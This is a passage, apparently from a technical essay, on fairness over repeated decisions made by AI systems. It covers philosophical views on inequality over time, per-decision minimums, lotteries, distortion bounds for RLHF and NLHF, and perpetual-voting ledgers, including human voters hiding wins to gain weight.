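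McKerlie proposed that egalitarians should object to those gaps. On his *simultaneous-segments* view, inequality between people during the same period is bad in itself, and a later reversal adds a second inequality instead of cancelling the first. In the weekly example, B's turn would therefore make matters worse. The view rules out amortised compensation, but it doesn't quite support a floor, because giving both groups nothing would be perfectly equal.

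Larry Temkin gave a more vivid version of the swap, which Kappel (1997) quotes in *Equality, Priority, and Time*. One man is healthy, rich and loved for forty years while another is a sick and penniless beggar, and then they exchange situations. Temkin also compared the views systematically, including one that matches childhood with childhood and old age with old age. Galanis and Veneziani report that he concluded each view seems plausible in some cases and implausible in others. They also show where the simultaneous-segments view fails, with a case in which the first party has 10 in all four periods and the second always has 0. If we add up the gaps in each period, this is no worse than swapping, so an auditor who used that measure couldn't distinguish a system that repays the second party from one that never does.

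In *Measuring the disvalue of inequality over time* (2003), Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen instead proposes comparing each person's best period with the other's best, and their worst with the other's worst. By this measure, the swap is equal and permanent disadvantage is unequal, which is what a defender of taking turns needs. But the two castes are also equal by this measure, and Galanis and Veneziani think its ethical basis is unclear.

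In a thesis on justice between age groups, Bidadanure objects that any choice of period shorter than a life is arbitrary. The weekly example has the same difficulty, because groups that take turns are always 10 apart if an auditor compares them every week, but always equal if the auditor compares them every fortnight. Bidadanure's own explanation of what is wrong with the castes is that one group dominates the other, and taking turns at domination doesn't make people equals. If she is right, the caste example would count against a system that let two groups of employees take turns disciplining each other, but not against taking turns to choose a restaurant.

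### Helping whoever is worst off now

Kappel replied to McKerlie and Temkin that their cases don't show that equality at a particular time matters. He argued that we are troubled because somebody is badly off, and that the *priority view* explains this better, since it holds that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. The two explanations differ on whether it would be any improvement to make the luckier party worse off without helping the other. Only caring about equality gives someone a reason to think so.

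McKerlie largely came to agree with this. In *Dimensions of Equality* (2001), he argued that priority at particular times is easier to defend than equality at particular times. Unlike Kappel, he also applied priority to whole lives, since a twenty-year-old seems to have a special claim over a sixty-year-old if doctors can save only one of them. In a later example of his, described by Bidadanure, Anna and Bob both have a welfare of 1 at first, and later Anna has 5 and Bob has 4. If we can give Bob one extra unit at either time, McKerlie would give it to him at first, when he is worse off, even though the total is the same either way.

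Whether priority supports a floor depends on how much extra weight it gives the worse-off. If the moral value of a group's welfare each week is its square root, the compromise is worth 2 + 2 = 4 and either favourite about 3.2. If the value is instead welfare raised to the power of 0.9, which gives the worse-off much less extra weight, the compromise is worth about 7.0 and either favourite about 7.9. If priority is applied to averages over the year, it permits amortised compensation under either weighting, because taking turns gives both groups 5 instead of 4. Even the square-root weighting, applied weekly, doesn't guarantee a minimum, since a large enough gain to A would outweigh B's loss.

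*Prioritarianism and the separateness of persons* objects that priority does not account for prudential justifications, in which a person's loss secures a benefit for that same person. When priority is applied week by week, B's bad week counts just as heavily whether the later benefit goes to B's members or to strangers. This is a serious weakness in judging repayment, where it matters who receives the benefit.

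### Having enough at each moment

Davies (2018), in *Health(care) and the Temporal Subject*, defends the view that people should have enough at every moment, and that anyone below this threshold has a much stronger claim to help than someone above it. He applies the view to healthcare, scoring a year in full health as 1 and death as 0. Adali's health is 0.2 until she is forty, when treatment raises it to 0.8 for the next forty years. Bilal has full health until forty, when an accident leaves him at 0.1 for the remaining forty years of his life. Adali's lifetime total is 40 and Bilal's is 44, so if we can offer further treatment to only one of them, on a lifetime view we should help Adali. Davies argues that Bilal has at least some claim to priority because the rest of his life will be so bad.

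A ledger can mislead in the same way as the lifetime totals, because a group that is well ahead from earlier decisions may still be unable to bear a loss today.

Davies thinks people have a claim on others to prevent or end their shortfall, though stronger claims can sometimes outweigh this one. He doesn't think they are entitled to compensation for every moment they spend below the threshold. Demanding equality at every moment would require two patients to schedule painful operations for the same time, so that neither was ever worse off than the other. Davies's view avoids this odd result because having enough doesn't depend on how anyone else is doing.

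Cass makes a similar argument about autonomy, the ability to live by one's own choices. Suppose one person's autonomy scores 2 in the first half of life and 3 in the second, while another's scores 5 and then 0. The sums are equal, but the second person spends half their life without the basic conditions for autonomy, and having had more earlier doesn't make up for that. Temkin (2009) argues more generally in *Aggregation within lives* that adding up gains and losses can give the wrong answer even within one life. So repaying the same person is necessary but may not be enough.

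Of these views, the requirement that everyone have enough most clearly supports a floor for each decision, and it allows losses to be repaid later as long as everyone still has enough. However, it concerns how well off people are at the time, not how well one decision serves them. A group that gets 0 points from this week's choice of restaurant still has enough to eat. The view justifies a floor when a decision could leave people without food, housing or basic liberties, but not the 4-point floor in the weekly example.

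### What to record

The designer should record what each person lost, how much, and whether they still had enough afterwards. The system can store these records under pseudonyms. If even that would be too intrusive, the designer could follow a random sample of volunteers instead. A sample can show that some people aren't being repaid, but it can't identify everyone who is still owed.

Turnover should be measured both for the whole group and for the members who have lost, because the overall rate can be low even when many of those who lost most have left. In a group that shares only a preference, anyone who changes their mind should count as having left but should keep their claim to repayment. If the system can repay people individually, it could repay whatever they are still owed when they leave.

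The designer should also record the delay between each loss and its repayment, in both decisions and calendar time, and set a limit on it in advance. If 1% of members leave between decisions and the designer wants at least 90% of those who lost to be present for the repayment, the system has to repay within 10 decisions. For 95%, the limit is 5. These limits don't account for the risk that the system stops before it repays, so any such risk is a reason to shorten them. An auditor can then check how much of the arrears the group has received and how much reached the people who bore the loss. The group of 1,000 received 100% of its arrears, and 82% reached the people who bore the loss.

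## Setting a minimum for every decision

Guaranteeing a minimum in every decision protects the people each decision affects without making them wait, so it avoids the problems of late and misdirected repayment. The designer has to choose a baseline, check whether any option meets it for every group, and work out how much the guarantee reduces total welfare.

### Choosing the baseline

The *status quo* baseline guarantees each group at least what it had before the AI system was introduced. It is easy to measure if there are good records, but it preserves any unfairness in the earlier arrangement. If A used to choose the restaurant every week, A's status quo is 10 and B's is 0, so this floor would force the system to keep choosing A's favourite.

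A *fair-share* baseline doesn't depend on history. It gives each group a share, in proportion to its size, of what the group would get if every decision went its way. In the weekly example, either group would get 10 if every decision went its way, so two groups of equal size have a fair share of 5 each. But no option gives both groups 5 in the same week.

A *basic-need* baseline is the threshold from the earlier test for deferring losses. Most decisions about restaurants or park hours won't bring any group close to it. If no option keeps every group above the threshold, the system should pass the decision to a person who can look for a better option. The designer shouldn't lower the threshold to fit the existing options.

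Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, suggest four more specific floors. The table applies them to the weekly example.

| Floor | Level for each group | Does any option meet it for both? |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than picking an option at random | 4.67 | No |
| No worse than letting a randomly chosen group decide | 5 | No |
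| Worse than a random pick by at most a set fraction (here one eighth) of the group's best possible gain over it | 4 | Yes, the compromise |
| The highest minimum that every group can have | 4 | Yes, the compromise |

Picking one of the three options at random gives each group an average welfare of 14/3, or about 4.67, but no single option gives both groups at least that much. Wojtowicz and colleagues can always meet this minimum because they apply it to average welfare over many decisions, which is a weaker guarantee than a minimum in each decision.

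### Checking that the floor is possible and what it costs

To find the highest possible floor, the designer looks at each option, notes the welfare of the group it serves worst, and takes the largest of those numbers:

$$f^{*}=\max_{x}\ \min_{g}\ W_g(x)$$

where *x* ranges over the options and *g* over the groups. Either favourite leaves one group with 0 and the compromise leaves both with 4, so *f\** is 4.

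The cost of a floor *f* is the share of total welfare that the system gives up by ruling out every option that falls below it:

$$\text{cost}(f)=1-\frac{\text{best total among options that meet } f}{\text{best total among all options}}$$

In the example, a floor of 4 reduces the total from 10 to 8, or by 20%. A floor of 1 causes the same loss, because it too leaves only the compromise. A designer who is willing to accept that loss may as well set the floor at 4. The size of the loss depends heavily on how good the compromise is. It would be 2% if the compromise gave each group 4.9, and 80% if it gave each group 1.

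In practice, the options change from one decision to the next, so the designer can run both calculations on a sample of past decisions to see how often a proposed floor would have been possible and how much would have been given up on average to meet it. Whoever draws up the options also has a lot of control over the result. In the three-option example, leaving out the compromise lowers the highest possible floor from 4 to 0, so an auditor should ask which options the system never considered.

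Groups don't always need to share one outcome. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give an example with two equally common types of user and two possible answers. Each type values a different answer at 1 and the other at 0. If everyone has to receive the same answer, or the same random mix of answers, average welfare is 1/2 whatever the system does. If the system can tell the types apart and give each the answer it values, average welfare is 1. A chatbot can often do this, but a city can't open one park at two different times for two groups that each want it to themselves.

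### Using a lottery when no option works

Suppose the compromise restaurant closes. Every remaining option leaves one group with 0, so the system cannot meet any positive realised floor. It can still toss a fair coin each week to choose between the two favourites. Each group then has an expected welfare of 5, more than the compromise gave it, and the total stays at 10.

The lottery gives the same guarantee however long the system lasts. B's half chance of winning is part of this week's decision, so B would have received its full guarantee even if the system shut down straight afterwards. The lottery also requires no record of past losses and no forecast of the system's lifetime. If the groups take turns instead, B reaches an average of 5 only if the system lasts until B's turn.

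The lottery doesn't protect the group that actually loses. B can expect 260 points over a year of weekly tosses, but the standard deviation is about 36 points, and there is a 57% chance that B will lose at least five weeks in a row at some point. This may be tolerable for restaurants, but a lottery can't replace a basic-need floor for housing support, because a half chance of keeping your home is no substitute for keeping it. A lottery is also hard to audit, since one outcome doesn't show whether the toss was fair. The system should draw its random numbers from a source that the developer can't influence and outsiders can check.

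The lottery loses no total welfare in the example only because both favourites have the highest total. Wojtowicz and colleagues measured how much welfare a similar lottery, *random dictatorship*, would lose on four sets of real choices. It picks a person at random and decides as that person would. Compared with maximising total welfare, it lost 15.7% on choices between kidney patients, 26.0% on language models' answers, 31.0% on deliveries of donated food and 41.8% on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. The loss was larger where people were more evenly divided.

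They also prove that the loss has no upper limit. It can grow very large when a small group cares intensely about something and nearly everyone else slightly prefers the opposite. Random dictatorship will usually pick someone from the majority, so the small group suffers a large loss for a tiny gain to the others. This pattern did not appear in the four datasets. Under random dictatorship, nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, but this may not be true of a minimum. If a system gives a group extra weight whenever its reported welfare falls below the minimum, the group may have a reason to exaggerate its losses.

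### A floor on average welfare

The main method that Wojtowicz and colleagues propose maximises total welfare subject to a limit on how badly anyone may do. They assume that each person's preferences are a set of weights on features of an outcome, such as how many years a kidney patient has been waiting. They can then summarise everything a model does across all the requests it receives as a single list of numbers, the model's *impact*, and calculate each person's welfare directly from that list. The designer solves

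$$\max_{\psi}\ \sum_n w_n U_n(\psi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad U_n(\psi)\ge b_n\ \text{for every person } n$$

where *ψ* is the impact, *U* is a person's welfare, *w* is the weight the designer gives them and *b* is their floor. The solution is the same as maximising welfare with extra weight for the people who would otherwise fall below their floors. The size of that extra weight is useful too, because it is the rate at which total welfare would fall if the designer raised that person's floor a little.

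A test of the method used the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared language models' answers. Maximising total welfare left some of them worse off than picking answers at random would have. So did random dictatorship and *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the standard method of training models on people's comparisons. With a floor, nobody fell below the chosen level. Average welfare dropped as the floor rose, and most of the drop came from accommodating the preferences of a small number of people.

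These results depend on knowing what requests the model will receive, and on the chosen features capturing what people care about. The tests protected individuals, but the method can also protect a group by using its members' average preference. Some members may then fall below the floor while the group stays above it.

The more important limitation for this choice is that the floor covers only the average. In the weekly example, giving B its favourite in two weeks out of five would meet an average floor of 4 without reducing the groups' total, while a floor of 4 in every decision reduces it by 20%. The average floor leaves B with nothing in the other three weeks, and a shutdown during one of them may leave B well short of that average.

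### Fair rounds and fair totals

Guaranteeing a minimum in every decision also guarantees one overall. *Repeated Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items* (Igarashi, Lackner and colleagues, 2023) studies people who divide the same items again and again, such as household chores or time on a shared computer. A division is *proportional* if each of *n* people gets at least 1/*n* of what they think all the items are worth. If every round is proportional, the whole sequence is too, because the shares add up. But a sequence can be proportional even if its rounds aren't. For example, if two people take turns with a single item, the sequence is proportional after two rounds, although one person gets nothing in each round.

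A division is efficient, or *Pareto-optimal*, if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. If a sequence of divisions is Pareto-optimal overall, so is every round, but a sequence of Pareto-optimal rounds may not be Pareto-optimal overall. Igarashi and colleagues show this with an example in which two people share two items over four rounds.

| | Value of item 1 | Value of item 2 | Fair share per round |
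|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Person 2 | 3 | 9 | 6 |

If person 1 takes both items for two rounds and person 2 takes both for the next two, they end with 18 and 24 points. No single round can be improved without taking something from the person who has both items. But if person 1 takes item 1 in every round and item 2 in only one, leaving item 2 to person 2 in the other three, they end with 21 and 27, which is 3 points more each. A system that checks each decision separately will miss this improvement because it comes from a trade between rounds.

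In the same example, a minimum set at each person's fair share can't be met in a single round, however the two items are divided, although both sequences meet it over four rounds. This is a strong argument for spreading fairness over time when the items are indivisible and the system is sure to finish the sequence, but a much weaker one if the system might stop early. Igarashi and colleagues prove that a proportional sequence may not exist when the number of rounds isn't a multiple of the number of people.

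With two people and an even number of rounds, there is always a sequence of allocations in which neither person envies the other's total, and in which removing one item would end any envy within a round. With more than two rounds, though, such a sequence may not be Pareto-optimal.

### When the system sees only comparisons

All these calculations treat the payoffs as known, but a language model's developer usually learns only which of two answers people prefer. Gölz and colleagues work out how much average welfare this can cost. In their model, each person values every answer between 0 and 1, and chooses answer *x* over answer *y* with probability

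$$\Pr(x\succ y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(u(x)-u(y))}}$$

where *u* is the value to that person and *β* measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. If each person supplies one comparison, then even with unlimited numbers of people no training method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

This is about 1.08 when *β* is 1, 2.5 when it is 5 and 5 when it is 10. More reliable choices make matters worse because there is less hesitation to show how strongly people prefer an answer. Someone who nearly always picks the answer they like slightly better gives the same response as someone who cares a great deal.

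In their proof, Gölz and colleagues consider a small minority who value one answer at 1 and the rest at 0. Everyone else values that answer at 0 and each of the others at a tiny amount. The minority's size is chosen so that every comparison between answers comes out fifty-fifty. The developer therefore can't tell which answer the minority needs, however many people it asks. This is a problem for anyone setting a minimum, because the data may not show which group has the most to lose.

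*Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF) achieves the best possible distortion. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a vote. RLHF fits a single set of scores to everyone's comparisons, as if they all came from one person. For large *β*, its distortion is at least roughly *β*, about twice the best possible. Developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its starting point. NLHF keeps the same guarantee under such a limit, but RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with *β*. These are worst cases, and opinion on RLHF may be shifting. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) lists a follow-up from the same year titled *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited: RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*.

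Low distortion doesn't guarantee each group a minimum. Suppose A makes up 90% of the users and B 10%, and each group values only its own favourite answer. A model that always gives A's favourite has the highest possible average welfare and a distortion of 1, but B gets nothing. Gölz and colleagues themselves call high average welfare a minimal requirement.

Brodkey and colleagues extend the guarantee to each group separately. Their method learns from one comparison per user and matches the same bound for every group on a list set in advance, even if the groups overlap. When *β* is 2, for example, each group eventually gets at least 76% of the welfare it would get from the single mix of answers that is best for it. The guarantee approaches 100% when nearly all of a group's members share a favourite answer. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-served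 group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 under NLHF.

This comes closer to a minimum for each group, but it guarantees only an expected value, averaged over the group's members. It also works only because the system can give different people different answers. If A and B have to go to the same restaurant, no method can give both of them 76% of 10.

### When options arrive one at a time

A system may also have to decide before all the options are known. *Stay or Switch?* (Fujii, Oh and Sakaue, 2026) studies a group that has a current option and receives one challenger each round. The rule keeps the current option or switches, based only on how people compare the two. A city's AI system might handle proposals to change a shared policy this way.

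Fujii and colleagues place people and options in a space where distance measures how badly an option suits a person. They define distortion as the total distance to the current option divided by the total distance to the best option so far. They aim to keep this ratio low in every round, so their guarantees don't depend on knowing when the system will stop.

If the majority decides each time, the options can drift further from everyone even though each new one wins its vote, and by round *t* the distortion can reach 2*t* − 1. A more cautious rule switches only when almost everyone is willing to. At round 100, for instance, it would switch only if no more than 2.5% of people preferred the current option. This keeps distortion at or below 12√*t* − 3, which is 117 at round 100, while majority voting can reach 199. Fujii and colleagues prove that no *deterministic* rule, one that never uses chance,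 can make distortion grow more slowly than order √*t*.

Choosing at random greatly lowers the distortion a rule can guarantee. If the system picks one person at random at the start and follows that person's preference in every round, expected distortion never exceeds 3 against an *oblivious* adversary, which fixes the whole sequence of options in advance. It never exceeds 5 against an *adaptive* adversary, which sees the earlier winners and can work out whom the system picked. No rule can guarantee less in either case.

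The system has to pick a person only once, because distortion can again grow in proportion to the number of rounds if it draws a new person every round. In one example, nearly everyone is happy with the first option, but one person slightly prefers the challengers. Sooner or later the system draws that person and switches. Every later challenger is just as bad for the others, so nobody can undo the switch. The weekly coin toss between restaurants doesn't have this problem, because both favourites are available again the following week.

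For groups, however, picking one person permanently is a very bad arrangement. If that person belongs to A, the system follows A's preferences in every round. The bound applies to the total averaged over the random draw, so it doesn't protect B from this outcome.

Collecting more information works better than putting one person in charge. Fujii and colleagues show that if people rank all the options that have arrived so far, a deterministic rule can keep distortion to at most 2 + √5, about 4.24, in every round.

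Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Distortion in Online Voting*, also let the rule see these fuller rankings, but they judge only the final winner. They consider welfare as well as distance, with each person's values for all the options adding up to 1. Distortion is much higher for welfare. With 64 voters and 8 options, the best deterministic rule has a worst-case distortion between about 339 and 343. A randomised rule does far better. Its distortion grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number of options and doesn't depend on the number of voters. The figure of 4.24 therefore doesn't apply to a system that measures welfare in points. Neither paper bounds what any particular group receives, so the system would still need a separate minimum.

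### Asking people which minimum they want

This mathematics doesn't determine how much total welfare a designer should give up for a floor. The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer put a similar question to students in the United States, Canada and Poland, and collected the results in their 1992 book *Choosing Justice*. Groups of five learned about four principles for distributing income: maximising the lowest income, maximising the average, maximising the average subject to a guaranteed minimum, and maximising the average subject to a limit on the gap between the highest and lowest incomes.

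The students discussed the principles and tried to agree unanimously on one before anyone knew which income they would receive. Groups that wanted a guaranteed minimum also had to agree on the amount. The experimenters then assigned each person a random income from a distribution that fitted the chosen principle, and paid them a small sum proportional to that income.

About 78% of the groups chose the highest average with a guaranteed minimum. Around 12% chose the highest average with no restriction, 9% chose the limit on the gap, and only about 1% chose to make the lowest income as high as possible. Most groups were willing to give up some of the average for a floor, but hardly any wanted the highest possible floor no matter how much it lowered the average. This is a reason not to set the floor at *f\** automatically when a slightly lower one would allow a much higher average.

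The students were playing for a few dollars, and the need for unanimity may have favoured a principle that looks like a compromise. More importantly, none of them knew who would end up at the bottom. Group A usually knows that it is the majority and that a minimum will mostly protect B, so it has less reason to agree to one. A designer could copy this part of the experiment by asking the groups to settle on a minimum before anyone knows whose preferences the system will tend to favour. The designer would also need to ask whether the minimum should apply to every decision or only over a whole year, because the students chose a minimum income and never had to decide this.

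## Keeping an account of losses and repaying them

If a minimum applies over a whole year, the system has to record who has already done well. The simplest way is to count how many results each person has approved of so far and give people with lower counts more say in the next decision. *Perpetual Voting* (Lackner, 2020) sets out a family of rules that work this way.

### Eight rounds with five people against three

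Suppose eight friends eat out together every week. Five of them only ever want pizza and three only ever want curry. A majority vote would choose pizza every time. One of Lackner's rules, which he calls Perpetual PAV, repeats three steps:

1. Give each person a weight of 1/(1 + *s*), where *s* is the number of past decisions they approved of.
2. Add up the weights of the people who approve of each option, and choose the option with the largest total.
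3. Add 1 to *s* for everyone who approves of the chosen option.

The table follows the rule for eight rounds. The baseline is the curry group's proportional share, which is 3/8 of a decision per round.

| Round | Total weight for pizza | Total weight for curry | Choice | Curry's wins so far | Curry group compared with its baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 3.00 | Pizza | 0 | 0.375 behind |
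| 2 | 2.50 | 3.00 | Curry | 1 | 0.25 ahead |
| 3 | 2.50 | 1.50 | Pizza | 1 | 0.125 behind |
| 4 | 1.67 | 1.50 | Pizza | 1 | 0.5 behind |
| 5 | 1.25 | 1.50 | Curry | 2 | 0.125 ahead |
| 6 | 1.25 | 1.00 | Pizza | 2 | 0.25 behind |
| 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Pizza (tie) | 2 | 0.625 behind |
| 8 | 0.83 | 1.00 | Curry | 3 | Level |

The curry group wins rounds 2, 5 and 8, and its arrears never exceed 0.625 of a decision. Lackner breaks the tie in round 7 with a fixed order of the options. If curry came first in that order, it would win round 7 and pizza would win round 8. The pattern repeats every eight rounds, with pizza winning five of them. The D'Hondt method uses the same arithmetic to allocate parliamentary seats.

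### What the account should count

The rule counts wins, and counting losses instead would make a difference. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (Kozachinskiy, Shen and Steifer, 2025) cites a proof by Lackner and Jan Maly that no rule of this type gives proportional shares if people's weights depend only on how often they have lost. For example, suppose five people want pizza and three want curry, and everyone starts with a weight of 1, which grows by 10% after each loss. Pizza wins the first six rounds. By then the curry lovers together outweigh the pizza lovers, and the two options alternate from that point on, so three of the eight people get half the decisions.

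The designer may want that. It gives each person roughly the same number of losses, whereas the first rule gives each group a share in proportion to its size. The designer has to choose between these aims before choosing a rule.

Decisions that everyone agrees on cause a different problem. Suppose the eight friends agree on their first ten dinners and only then divide into pizza and curry lovers. Each friend then has ten past wins and a weight of 1/11. Under the first rule, pizza wins the next eight rounds and the curry group has to wait for the ninth. Without the ten agreed dinners, the curry group would have won the second round. Lackner points out that someone could manipulate the result by adding uncontroversial decisions to the agenda.

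One of his other rules, Perpetual Consensus, avoids this. It adds 1 to everyone's balance in each round and subtracts a total equal to the number of voters, split equally among the people who approve of the result and have a positive balance. If all eight friends approve and have positive balances, each gains 1 and loses 1, so no balance changes. If only the five pizza lovers approve, each of them gains 1 and loses 1.6. Of the eight rules Lackner compared, only this one gave proportional shares when preferences never change, kept unanimous decisions from affecting later ones, and limited how many times in a row anyone could lose. In his simulations, repeated random dictatorship performed worse than most of the rules that keep a ledger.

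### How often anyone has to lose

A person can still lose many times under proportional shares. Kozachinskiy and colleagues ask how low a rule can keep everyone's *dissatisfaction*, the number of decisions a person did not approve of.

If two people disagree in every round, one of them loses each time, so after *T* rounds one of them has lost at least *T*/2 times under any decision rule. A ledger can help divide these losses between them, but it can't stop the losses from growing in proportion to the number of decisions.

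A better guarantee is possible if people agree most of the time. With two options per round, the *conflict number* is the highest number of rounds in which any one pair of people has no option that suits them both. With *k* options, it is the highest such number for any one group of up to *k* people. If the conflict number is *C* and there are at least *k* people, no rule can guarantee everyone fewer than *C*/*k* losses.

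The main practical rule that Kozachinskiy and colleagues propose borrows a method from machine learning called exponential weights. Everyone starts with a weight of 1, and each loss multiplies that person's weight by 1 + *ε*, where *ε* is a small number. In every round, the rule chooses the option that adds least to the total of all the weights. For *N* people, each person's dissatisfaction *D* is then at most

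$$D=O\!\left(T^{\,1-\frac{1}{k+1}}\,(C\,k\,\ln N)^{\frac{1}{k+1}}\right)$$

where *O* hides a constant factor. With two options and a fixed conflict number, the limit grows in proportion to *T* to the power of 2/3. Making 1,000 times as many decisions therefore raises the limit on anyone's losses only 100 times, and the limit on the share of decisions they lose falls to a tenth of what it was.

The proof uses the fact that nobody's weight can exceed the total. Someone who has lost *D* times has a weight of (1 + *ε*) to the power of *D*. If people seldom conflict, there is usually an option that only a small share of the total weight opposes, so the total grows slowly and *D* must stay small. Kozachinskiy and colleagues also prove a lower limit, which for two options grows roughly with the square root of *T*. They know of no practical rule that achieves it, because their only method for finding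 one takes exponential time.

If groups A and B in the weekly example each approve only of their own favourite, they conflict every week, so *C* equals *T* and the guarantee doesn't help them. The guarantee suits a system whose users usually have an acceptable option in common.

An alternative rule, which gives priority to whoever has lost most often, can fail badly. Suppose 20 people choose between pizza and curry for 20 weeks. In the first week, Ann wants only pizza, Ben wants only curry, the other 18 accept either, and Ben loses. In the second week, Ben wants only pizza and the 18 want only curry. Ben is the only person with a loss, so the rule chooses pizza and 18 people lose. Ann and Ben accept anything from then on, and the same two-week pattern repeats with two of the remaining 18, then with two more, and so on. By the end, somebody has lost ten times, although no two people ever disagreed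 more than once. The exponential rule would have chosen curry in the second week, because Ben's weight would have been only slightly above 1, compared with a combined weight of 18 for the others.

Majority voting is even worse. Suppose one person wants pizza every week for 50 weeks, a different pair wants curry each week, and everyone else accepts either. The pizza lover loses all 50 times by one vote and never disagrees with the same person twice.

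### What groups can claim and what it costs

These limits protect individuals, but a group may also claim a share of the decisions. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2024) studies *proportional justified representation*, a version of the usual proportional standard that also covers groups that agree in only some rounds. If 40% of people agree on some option in half of the rounds, at least 20% of all decisions, rounded down, should suit someone in that group. The standard applies to every possible group, so nobody has to list the groups in advance.

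Its weakness is that a decision counts toward a group's claim even if only one member approves of it. In an example from Chandak and colleagues, two of four voters both approve of option *a* in all eight rounds. One of them also approves of *b* and the other of *c*. They are half of the voters, so they can claim four decisions. The system can meet that claim by choosing *b* twice and *c* twice, but then each of them approves of only two decisions. A stronger standard, *extended justified representation*, requires at least one member to approve of four decisions. The other member has no such guarantee, so the system still needs the individual records described earlier.

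Chandak and colleagues show that an online rule can meet the weaker standard. The rule, adapted from an idea of the mathematician Lars Edvard Phragmén, treats each decision as a burden of 1 shared by the chosen option's supporters. It chooses the option whose supporters would then have the lowest burden each. With the eight friends, it produces the same order of wins as the table. A rule given only the number of rounds in advance can meet the stronger standard for groups that agree in every round. Meeting it for all groups requires knowing everyone's preferences in advance.

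Proportional shares usually reduce the total number of approvals. In the eight-friend example, choosing pizza every week earns 40 approvals over eight weeks, while the proportional sequence earns 34. Teh calculates how large this loss can become by dividing the highest possible number of approvals by the highest number that a representative sequence can reach. This ratio is similar to distortion, but the loss comes from a fairness requirement rather than a lack of information.

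The main result is that the loss depends on how much representation the system promises. Suppose that ten out of 100 people share a favourite option, and each of the other 90 approves only of an option that nobody else wants. Choosing the shared favourite every time earns ten approvals per round. The table shows the ratio of these approvals to those earned by a sequence that represents everyone.

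| Rounds | If each person gets at least one decision they approve of | If each person gets their full proportional share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 200 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 5.3 |

A promise of one decision each uses up 90 rounds, which matters less the longer the system runs. A promise of full shares uses up 90% of the rounds however long it runs. Teh proves that the same difference holds in general. With *n* people and *ℓ* rounds, where *ℓ* is at least *n*, the ratio under the weaker promise never exceeds

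$$\frac{\ell}{\ell-n+2\sqrt{n}-1}$$

This approaches 1 as the number of rounds grows. Under the stronger standards, the ratio can stay proportional to the square root of *n* even when there are many times more rounds than people. These are worst cases, in which most people share no preferences with anyone.

Finding the best sequence is also hard. Teh proves it is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. The problem becomes manageable when people fall into a few types whose members always approve of the same options, as they might in a system that serves a handful of groups.

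### Proportional shares without a ledger

All these rules except random dictatorship need a record of past decisions. In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) ask whether one fixed rule can give everyone a proportional share without a record. They study rules that rank items by score. For example, a food charity might score each possible delivery by multiplying distance and need by separate weights and adding the results. Each type of person has their own preferred weights, which we can picture as an arrow. The designer has to combine everyone's arrows into one.

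The usual method is to average people's preferences, which can completely override a minority. If 70% of people want the exact opposite of what the other 30% want, the average ranks every pair of items the way the majority does, and the minority disagrees with every ranking.

Baharav and colleagues instead use the *angular mean*, the direction that minimizes the sum of squared angles to each type's arrow, weighted by that type's share of the population. In the example, it lies 54° from the majority's arrow and 126° from the minority's. Two arrows *φ* degrees apart give the same order for a random pair of items with probability 1 − *φ*/180, so the majority agrees with the system on 70% of pairs and the minority on 30%.

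The paper proves that this works for any number of types. If a type makes up a share *α* of the population, the angular mean lies at most 180 × (1 − *α*) degrees from that type's arrow. On average, the type therefore agrees with the system on at least a share *α* of pairs. The proof assumes that the items' features are equally likely to point in any direction.

The rule gives proportional shares without a record of past decisions, but only in expectation and only when new items keep arriving. If the same two restaurants come up every week, a fixed rule always makes the same choice and the minority never wins. The rule also doesn't compensate a group that has had a run of bad luck. Baharav and colleagues prove that no fixed rule of this kind can guarantee every type its share in each batch of items, although the shortfall shrinks as the batches get larger.

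The guarantee is very weak for small groups. One test used the preferences of 404 people about which patients should receive kidneys. People's weights were similar enough for every method to do well, so Baharav and colleagues reduced the data to the two features that divided people most. The ordinary average then gave the worst-served person 0.3 times their proportional share, while the angular mean gave 3.3 times. But one person's proportional share is only about 0.25%, so 3.3 times that means agreement on less than 1% of pairs. A random ranking would agree with each person on about half. A more flexible rule, which adjusts its ranking within each batch to favour people who have had less influence on it so far, reached 76 times the share, or about 19% of pairs.

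### Hiding a win to gain weight

A ledger gives more weight to people who seem to have lost, so people can gain by hiding a win. *Online Temporal Voting* reports that under all of Lackner's weighted rules, nobody can get a better result in the current round by misreporting, but they can over several rounds.

Suppose three people all want option *a* in the first round, and each wants something different in the second. If they are all honest, they have equal weights in the second round and a tie-break picks the winner. But suppose one of them pretends to want *b* in the first round. Option *a* still wins by two votes to one, and the ledger records a loss for the person who lied. She then has the most weight in the second round, so she gets what she wants in both rounds. If she had been honest, she might have got it only in the first.

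This is called *free-riding*, and it can harm the liar's own group. Suppose the eight friends eat out 80 times under a rule that guarantees proportional representation. The three curry lovers can claim 30 dinners. If one of them starts voting for something else, the ledger records only two curry voters, and the rule guarantees them just 20. A promise of at least one decision each is safer, since a single liar can't break it.

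Free-riders lie when the result is already certain, because lying then carries no risk for them. An auditor can therefore check whether a group opposes the winner more often in one-sided votes than in close ones. It would also be suspicious if people kept using options they said they didn't want.

A fixed rota removes the incentive to lie, because each person's answer counts only on their turn, when the system picks something they approve of. After *q* full cycles, every group has received at least *q*/(*q* + 1) of its proportional claim, which is 91% after ten cycles. The early rounds can be much less fair. If the curry lovers come last in the order, they wait through five pizza dinners. The rota also ignores how many people like an option, so it may pass over one that suits everybody. No known rule prevents all misreporting and also guarantees proportional shares over a short sequence,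 but nobody has proved that such a rule is impossible.

### People who miss some decisions

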